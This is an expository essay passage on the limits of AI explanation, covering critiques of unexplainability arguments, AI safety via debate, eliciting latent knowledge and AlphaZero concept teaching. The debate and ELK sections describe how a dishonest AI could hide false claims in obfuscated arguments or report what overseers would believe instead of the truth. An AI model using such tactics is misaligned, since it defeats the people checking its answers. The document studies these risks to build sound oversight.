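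Another argument relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program could list leaves some truths about whole numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions must be unexplainable. But any decision a computer has made came from a finite computation, and a full record of that computation proves that it led to the decision, though the record may be far too long to read. There may be no proof that the decision was correct, but in that case the system had no such proof either.

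He also predicts that no person could grasp a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and has no fixed relation to the difficulty of an idea. As evidence, he cites the quantitative part of an entrance test for graduate school, on which prospective mathematics students average 163 and prospective history students 148. Those averages describe the people who choose each subject and don't show who could learn it.

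Yampolskiy's comparison between kinds of computing machine is a stronger argument. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether brackets match in formulas with no limit on nesting depth, because it eventually runs out of memory to count the open brackets. A machine with unlimited memory can. Yampolskiy thinks that people facing a superintelligence will be like the first machine, at least in practice, because human short-term memory holds about seven items and a computer's could hold a trillion. But a person with paper can match brackets nested far deeper than seven levels, so the comparison applies mainly to explanations whose parts a reader can't work through separately and write down.

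Yampolskiy ends by claiming that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. The factorisation of 8051 by a difference of squares is a counterexample, at least for explanations of a result.

### From the expert systems people built to every possible rule

The counting argument cannot show that a particular language model lacks a short set of rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* tries to show this from history instead, arguing that a complete set of readable rules would amount to an expert system and so be weaker than the model. It concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules do not capture.

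The argument is weak where it generalizes from the expert systems people built to every possible set of readable rules. People built those systems mostly in the 1980s, by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if–then rules. Ten pages of rules, at 500 words a page and 10 bits a word, could take 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms, and people have tried a tiny fraction of them. The builders were also limited to what specialists could put into words, while someone extracting rules from a trained network would not be.

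The paper's claim that readable rules are weaker than language models also depends on what "readable" means. Yampolskiy observes that one could, in principle, convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements. If "readable" means that a person could read any one line, the claim is false, because the tree would be exactly as capable as the network. If it means that a person could take in the whole set of rules, the paper is claiming that no short set is as capable as a language model, which the failures of the 1980s can't establish.

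The paper also argues from the example of Cook Ding, who carves an ox with perfect ease in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment earlier. The paper argues that separate rules can never capture variables that continuously depend on one another in this way. But Newton's law of gravitation captures such variables in a few symbols. The planets continuously affect one another's motion, so the equations are hard to solve, but they are easy to write down. In any case, a language model on a digital computer runs in separate steps, on numbers with a limited number of digits.

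The paper also cites Gödel to argue that a language model could not explain itself. Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it does not prevent a system from describing itself. As an exercise, programmers write programs that print their own complete code. The paper objects that if a larger system explained the model instead, people would need someone to explain the larger system. They would not need this if they could check the explanation without understanding the system that produced it, perhaps by asking that system questions about the explanation.

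Even if no set of rules covered everything a language model can do, rules might still capture more than the old expert systems achieved. The paper acknowledges that partial and approximate findings about the inside of a network can be valuable for science and safety.

### Short truths with enormous proofs

A statement can have a proof that is far too long for anyone to read, and whether it also has a short one can depend on the axioms. Gödel showed this in 1936. His speed-up theorem is easiest to see with this sentence:

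This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols.

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Gödel found a way to express sentences about proofs as statements about numbers.

If the sentence did have a proof that short, the sentence would be false, and checking each step of the proof within Peano arithmetic would prove it false. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no proof that short exists, and the sentence is true.

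Peano arithmetic can also prove the sentence. There are only finitely many texts with fewer than a googolplex symbols, and one can check each to confirm that it isn't a proof of the sentence. But any proof in Peano arithmetic must have at least a googolplex symbols. The argument in the previous paragraph took only a few lines because it assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that assumption. If mathematicians add the assumption as an axiom, they can turn those few lines into a short formal proof.

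Some statements have a proof of n symbols in the stronger system, but their shortest proof in the weaker one is longer than 2ⁿ symbols. The same is true for any other function of n that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows.

The sentence about a googolplex is artificial, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns lists of branching diagrams in which the first has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on. If such a list is long enough, some diagram in it will fit inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove that some length is enough, but its shortest proof is far longer than the one that stronger axioms give. The number of symbols in it is at least a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

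A superhuman system might similarly offer a short proof to readers willing to accept a new axiom. People accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent because they have a clear idea of the whole numbers it describes. They would have no such reason to accept an unfamiliar axiom that was merely useful to the system, so they might have to take it on trust. The theorem is also encouraging, because a result may still have a short explanation even if its proof in familiar terms is enormous.

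### Explanations that answer one question

A complete explanation has to cover every input, but people usually want to know about something narrower. Suppose a program uses thirty yes/no facts about a patient to decide whether to prescribe a drug, and always refuses if the patient has kidney failure. The rule "nobody with kidney failure gets the drug" is exactly right for half of the roughly 1.07 billion possible combinations of these facts, however irregular the decisions are for the rest. Rao similarly finds that an explanation can be much simpler and still accurate if it covers only one region of inputs instead of the whole system.

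Rao also argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, interpretable explanations and negligible error at the same time. The court in the Austrian credit case asked for much less than that. It wanted an accurate account of how the procedure had treated one customer's data.

Some impossibility results apply only to one form of explanation, and a less demanding form avoids them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance to a model can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose applicants' incomes and tax bills rise and fall together. One model may rely mostly on income, and an equally good one mostly on tax. A ranking that has to put one above the other may change whenever developers retrain the model. A ranking that can leave the two unordered avoids this problem, and an applicant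 loses little by hearing that income and tax together decided the outcome.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a faithful and useful explanation exists if one of the models that people can build from explanations is nearly optimal. One assumption is that a badly unfaithful explanation can't produce a nearly optimal model by accident. This is doubtful. A contestant could factor 8051 by trial division and then explain the answer as a difference of squares, 90² − 7². That explanation would misdescribe how the contestant found the factors, but it would still give the right ones.

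Some questions about how a system behaves on every input also have short answers. If the software caps every dose at 50 milligrams, no patient will receive more, and a nurse can know this without knowing how the network chooses doses. The theorems don't rule out such guarantees, but they don't ensure that every important question has one. For example, nobody knows of a cap that would settle whether the system will ever give a doctor misleading advice.

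## Theory of how a weaker judge could check a stronger system

A person who can't read a whole explanation may still be able to check its conclusion by asking questions. Suppose someone tells a colour-blind judge that one of two balls is red and the other green, but they look identical to her. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Someone who sees two colours will always know. If the balls were the same colour, the claimant would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the judge has strong evidence that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

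Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The prover, who makes the claim, may know far more than the judge but can't predict the judge's questions.

A judge can catch an error with a few random questions if any error would make most of the answers wrong. Suppose a prover claims that two long polynomials in x, both of degree 100 or less, always give the same value. If the claim is false, they agree for at most 100 values of x. A judge who picks x at random from the first million whole numbers and compares the results therefore has at most one chance in 10,000 of missing the error. Ordinary arguments lack this property, because one sentence can be false while all the others are true.

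### Debate between two systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to find false statements made by the first. Developers train two systems, Alice and Bob, to win debates against each other, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm this for a given setting.

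"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches or summer temperatures.

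This can save a lot of reading. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576), when the true count is 82,025. The obvious way to check her claim is to read an argument of about a million steps, one for each number. At ten seconds a step, that would take the judge four months, working day and night.

Instead, the judge asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Alice's two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong. If she says 43,390 and 38,636, Bob objects to the upper half, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. The disputed range shrinks to 524,288 numbers, then 262,144, and after 20 rounds it contains a single number that Alice says is prime. Bob names a factor, the judge checks it with one division, and Alice loses. A range of about a trillion numbers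 would take only 40 rounds.

The same method works for any long calculation if Alice states the result at the halfway point. If the calculation starts correctly and ends with a wrong result, one of the halves must contain a mistake, and Bob says which.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to estimate how much debate could widen the range of questions a judge can decide. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Trying every combination of n yes/no choices is not polynomial, because each additional choice doubles the work. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE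 because an algorithm can reuse the same memory for each number and keep a running total. Finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is also in PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Without help, this judge can decide only problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If one system supplies evidence, the judge can also decide problems whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can check that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 by multiplying them. If two debaters always make the best possible statements, every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, has a polynomial-time judge that can decide it.

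The proof uses the fact that one can write any PSPACE problem as a question about a game:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning yes. The formula means that Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on until the judge says yes. If the right answer is yes, Alice can always win, and otherwise Bob can. With ten possible statements at each of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ possible debates, but the judge hears only one. Similarly, a novice who can count the score in Go can see who won a game between perfect players, and so learn which side had the better position.

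Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only", since no real system can play perfectly in every such game. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of how people could supervise systems that solve PSPACE problems should centre on learning, though it grants that it is tempting to conclude such supervision is possible. The focus on learning seems right to me, because a winning strategy is useful only if training can find it.

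### Mistakes that neither side can find

Bob could refute the false count because he knew how many primes each range contained. Without such knowledge, he might not have found the error. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics problems with human debaters and judges, and report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

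Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding a factor. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2 to the power N − 1 by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no factor between 2 and its square root. She splits that range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Reaching a single number takes about a thousand halvings, and he would have to guess correctly in nearly all of them. If he guesses wrong once, all of Alice's later claims are true and she wins.

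Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for hiding a false claim. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. She then defends each of them in the same way. After ten rounds, only one of her 1,024 claims is false, so a judge who checks a few at random will probably find nothing wrong.

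The judge can't simply reject arguments of this kind, because an honest argument with 1,024 essential steps looks much the same. A dishonest Bob can say that the honest argument probably contains an error he can't locate. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest physics arguments. The arguments had around 30 claims before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

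In the RSA case, Bob might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but they found no similar sign in the physics arguments. They conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. In complexity theory, this shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check, possibly using random choices.

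Experts often know things for reasons they can't break into steps that a layperson could follow. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may recognise which approach will work, using concepts that make the argument short. Without those concepts, the argument may become so long and unfamiliar that even the physicist couldn't find a mistake in it. A superhuman system could have the same difficulty explaining itself to people.

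### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make Alice write out her whole argument, but that gives up most of the savings. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task instead. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, and the judge decides the last claim reached. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns more the larger the error is.

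Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob wins without finding the mistake by giving each smaller claim a 99% chance of being true and saying that they are certainly not all true. This is consistent because he also gives probabilities for combinations of claims. Alice will most likely choose a true claim, where Bob is off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. If she hides the mistake among 100 further claims, his error falls to about one in 10,000.

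A dishonest Bob could defeat a true claim by making tiny errors in many probabilities, so the protocol needs arguments that small errors can't overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

If 66 of 99 studies show a drug to be effective, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies favour it. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most about a 4% chance of being overturned, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies favour the drug, one wrong study is enough to overturn the claim, and the chance of that could be as high as 50%. A proof with 99 essential steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, could have up to a 99% chance of failing.

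Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d rounds, if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every claim in it, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore can't match an honest prover's reward unless nearly all her answers are right. The first version of the theorem contained an error, which a July 2026 revision corrected by redefining stability.

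Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's if each step has few claims. But the bound on his work grows about eightfold with each claim added to a step, so ten claims multiply it by more than a billion. The drug example illustrates stability well, but Bob couldn't use this strategy on 99 studies at once.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can defeat her even when she is right. The protocol then rejects a true answer. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it doesn't help in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

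The guarantee also holds only on average, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this limitation with a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random for the next round. The probabilities he uses depend on the argument's structure, and he doesn't need to know which claim is false.

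If Alice claims that 66 of the 99 studies are sound and favour the drug, when fewer than half are sound and favour it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those. Suppose each study's soundness depends in the same way on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, making 970,299 claims at the lowest level. One debate then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 190 debates have a 95% chance of exposing it. The judge answers only one question in each debate.

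Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn the judge's opinions only by asking for them. Interactive proofs with a single prover can avoid this limit when the judge is a known program. They can decide every problem in PSPACE, because the program's calculation can be rewritten as polynomials, and a false claim about polynomials is wrong at almost every point. To do the same with a human judge, someone would have to "read the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

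A second debater is most useful if it can do work that the judge can't. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, an exchange with a single prover can replace the debate and give the same guarantees.

These protocols still depend on the judge's answer to the last question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for both how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 30% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 40% of the time, and it survives ten independent rounds at most about once in 10,000 times. But a person who lacks a concept is likely to make the same mistake every time, and then more rounds won't help.

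### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system may also know something that no person can observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated equipment. The AI's predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people.

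The forecast video also looks good if a thief is going to replace the diamond on the pedestal with a convincing fake. If the predictor forecasts that video by working out what will happen in the room, it must represent the theft somewhere in its internal activity. The developers want to train another part, the reporter, to read that activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

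The owners can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. The direct translator uses the predictor's activity to report where the diamond is, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when the owners most need the truth. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

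Christiano and colleagues test each proposed training method by looking for a possible situation in which it would produce a human simulator. The situation doesn't have to be likely, since they want a method that works in the worst case.

One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the videos with what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would fail this test, but one that simulates an ideal viewer, who considers every trick a person could think of, would pass. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics unknown to people.

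AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate, could teach people the missing physics. But learning to predict may take much less computation than learning to explain. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the second system might take far more computation, so people using the same amount as the predictor would always know less than it does. They could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but the most accurate model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber.

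Other proposals try to make the human simulator harder to learn. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, so developers could penalise complicated reporters. But if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, a reporter that translates the predictor's activity into statements about diamonds might be even more complicated. Penalising long computations has a similar weakness. Developers could also check whether answers are consistent across many situations, but a dishonest reporter might learn to give false answers that are consistent.

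The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a later strategy based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answers for both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might also earn that reward by responding to some irrelevant difference in the predictor's activity.

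Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method can guarantee an honest AI if it relies only on feedback about the AI's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. This result is narrower than the title suggests, because such training might still produce an honest AI most of the time, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the AI's internal activity. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses the harder task of telling whether an AI predicts that a diamond will stay in place or that someone will tamper with the cameras watching it.

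### Right verdicts without understanding

Christiano and colleagues point out that if an honest reporter says the diamond will be gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works. A true one-word answer is enough explanation for that decision, but it would not help an engineer fix the weakness that the thief was going to exploit.

The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate, hopes that whenever people rely on an answer, the process will end with a person fully understanding why it is correct. The protocols guarantee less. In the debate about primes, the judge fully understands only the last division. That division shows that Alice's count is wrong, but the judge still can't work out the right count or extend it to two million. The figures for the two halves suggest that primes become rarer among larger numbers, but the debate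 doesn't explain why.

How much a judge learns depends partly on how Alice divides her argument. If she splits a long proof at its middle line, the judge learns almost nothing about its strategy, but if she splits it into its main ideas, the judge gets an outline. Alice is rewarded for winning, so training gives her no reason to choose the more instructive division unless it also helps her win. Developers who wanted judges to understand the argument would have to reward understanding separately, for example by testing whether a judge could solve a related problem alone after the debate.

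## Experiments in teaching people what a machine has learned

The simplest way to test whether a machine has taught someone anything is to give that person new problems to solve alone. Researchers were doing this with chess endgames by the 1980s, because computers could already play some endgames perfectly but gave no reasons for their moves.

### Perfect play without reasons

An endgame table lists every position with a particular set of pieces and records the result of best play from each. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. To find White's wins, it first finds every position where White can give checkmate at once and records each as a win in one move. It then finds the positions where every move Black can make leads to a win in one. Positions where White can move to one of those are wins in two. The program continues in this way until it finds no more wins.

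A player with the table can look up the position after each legal move and choose the move that wins fastest, but the table contains no explanation of why it does.

In 1983, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a table of about 121 million chess positions with king and two bishops against king and knight. Specialists had believed that the side with the knight could draw by using a formation described by the analysts Kling and Horwitz. The table showed that the bishops generally win, if one ignores the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

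John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, spent a long time studying this endgame with the table and divided a sample win into five phases of play. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call him the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that, when later tested, he could not master the whole endgame but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

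Players can benefit from a table that someone else has studied and written about. At a 1992 tournament in Linares, Spain, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to this endgame. *A Database as a Second* reports that Timman prepared with published computer analysis and won, but that endgame tables otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then tried queen against two bishops, which experts considered even harder to understand. They asked thirteen grandmasters to comment on a 71-move win, the longest in the table, and to divide it into phases if possible. Only three replied, and all three asked them to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the grandmasters, though some may have been too busy to reply.

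Michie (1982) used the term "human window" in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* when discussing which machine-made rules people can understand. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes the window as the class of programs with the right balance between storage and calculation. An endgame table with 121 million entries takes almost no calculation to use, but it falls outside the window because nobody can memorise it. A short program that searches every continuation to the end gives the same perfect moves, but it also falls outside, because no person could do the calculation.

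Some endgames have a rule simple enough for people to use. Suppose White has a pawn on h5, three moves from becoming a queen, and White's king is too far away to help. If it is Black's move, Black can catch the pawn if the black king can step into the four-by-four block of squares with corners at e5 and h8. A beginner can learn this in a minute and apply it at a glance. Nobody knew of such a rule for two bishops against a knight, and the table couldn't show whether one existed.

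Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted software that would find concepts in raw data and then teach them to experts. An early step was CIGOL, a program by the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton. In one session, a user typed in two illegal chess positions, both with a white rook on h1. The white king was on c4 and the black king on d5 in the first position, and they were on c5 and d6 in the second. CIGOL first generated the rule that every position with the rook on h1 and the kings on those two files was illegal, which the user rejected. It then generated a new relation, labelled p39, that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. The user recognised this as the relation between neighbouring ranks and named it "adjacent".

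The exchange worked because the user already had the concept and only needed to recognise it. The exchange doesn't show that a program could teach a concept that was new to everyone.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Michie's 1988 criteria distinguish three kinds of learning program. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a logical rule. An ultra-strong learner teaches the rule to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

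Muggleton and colleagues defined the comprehensibility of a rule in a way that can be measured, and *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces their definition. People study a rule briefly and then classify new cases without looking at it again. Their average accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility for that group of people, so a rule may be comprehensible to physicists but not to children. The time they spend studying the rule is a separate measure.

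The first successful test, in 2018, used inductive logic programming, in which a program searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The concept being taught was relational, meaning it depended on how things are connected. "Grandparent" is a familiar example: X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that participants could not reliably work out the concept from examples, but could apply the program's definition to new cases.

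So people may be able to use a concept they would not have found themselves. This means that failing to discover an idea is poor evidence of being unable to grasp it, which matters for the philosophical dispute about human limits. The test covers only part of understanding, though, because someone could classify every case correctly by following the definition mechanically.

Machine-made rules can also make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Lun Ai, 2020) compared people who learned simple two-player games by themselves with people who also received rules that a program had learned. Some of the rules fell within the "cognitive window", a proposed limit on mental effort that develops Michie's idea. Compared with people who learned alone, those given rules within the window did significantly better, and those given rules outside it did significantly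 worse.

According to the theory behind the experiment, a rule does harm if learning it requires searching through more possibilities than working memory can handle. Surprisingly, learners didn't ignore the unhelpful rules. They may have spent their effort trying to follow them instead of noticing patterns in the games. A correct explanation can still leave people worse off than no explanation, so asking a superhuman system to explain more will not always help.

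Language models can turn a formal rule into ordinary prose, but *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that their explanations were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing which example to ask about next. Newer models may do better, but good prose can't do much to help people understand a rule that has too many parts to keep in mind.

### How researchers looked for new concepts in AlphaZero

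The programs in those experiments expressed what they had learned as rules, but AlphaZero's knowledge is spread across the weights of a neural network. AlphaZero learned only from games against itself. For each position, its network produces a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (the value). A search then explores continuations, concentrating on moves to which the policy gives higher probabilities, and uses the values of the positions it reaches to choose a move.

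McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network's activity. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts people didn't have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They released the study in 2023 and published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), in PNAS.

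Schut and colleagues first checked whether there was anything new to find. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, ran them through the network, and recorded the activity of the 16,384 units in one of its later layers. They calculated that reproducing the recordings took 8,269 independent patterns for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They treat the difference as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. This is weak evidence, because an extra pattern of activity may not be a concept that anyone could use.

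To find individual concepts, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that some concept accounted for the choice, and that a weighted sum of the activity in a layer could represent it. For each concept they looked for a list of weights v, one for each unit, that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

as small as possible while satisfying

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

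Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results, which gives the position a score for that concept. Keeping the total of the weights small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept depends on as few units as possible.

Suppose the layer had only two units. Over three moves, the first unit has activities of 3, 4 and 5 in the chosen line, and 1, 1 and 2 in the rejected line. The second has 4, 2 and 7 in the chosen line, and 5, 1 and 7 in the rejected line. Only the first unit is more active in the chosen line at every move, so the concept puts all its weight on that unit. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the published inequality, so a working version has to require a minimum difference between the scores.

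Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, so fewer lists of weights fit. To focus on ideas AlphaZero learned late in training, they used only positions where one version of the program disagreed with a somewhat stronger version about the best move.

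Once they had a concept's weights, they searched for other positions, which they called prototypes, where AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher on that concept than a rejected line at every step. Each prototype can be used as a chess puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

Many of the concepts were probably familiar or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. A second student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

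They then tested the concepts that were left for novelty by trying to rebuild each concept's list of weights from patterns of activity. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games gave a closer match than the same number of patterns from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original concepts passed both tests. A concept could pass the second test even if grandmasters already understood it, for example if they rarely reached positions where it mattered.

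### Four grandmasters

The students in the final experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was world champion from 2000 to 2007, and Gukesh won the title in 2024, after taking part. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two players had the same set.

In the first phase, the players tried to solve the puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines of play. In the third, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle was for. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores don't identify the players.

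| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle from the first phase, in which White has to choose a square for a bishop, shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square close to the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black drove it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The resulting position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

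The difference matters in one line from Schut and colleagues, in which Black castles next. The two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black then moves the other knight to g4, opening a bishop's attack on the queen. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then captures the bishop. White has gained a knight, a bishop and a pawn for the queen. Players usually count a queen as nine points, a knight or bishop as three and a pawn as one, so White has given up nine points for seven and has no immediate attack. Yet White is better, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

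After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 would be a hook for White's pawns. White can advance a pawn to g5 to attack it and open lines towards the king. This explains the result well and uses only words that chess players already know.

The concept behind the puzzle is harder to explain. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to advance the b-pawn, although this exposes White's king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as placing one's pieces better and holding back the opponent's while exploiting tactical weaknesses. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two positions have in common. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

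Unlike p39, which the user could name at once, this concept still has no name. If the player did learn it, people can learn a machine's concept without anyone being able to define it. This fits what Michie and Hayes-Michie observed about human experts, who pass on most of their skill through carefully chosen and ordered examples because they can't put much of it into rules.

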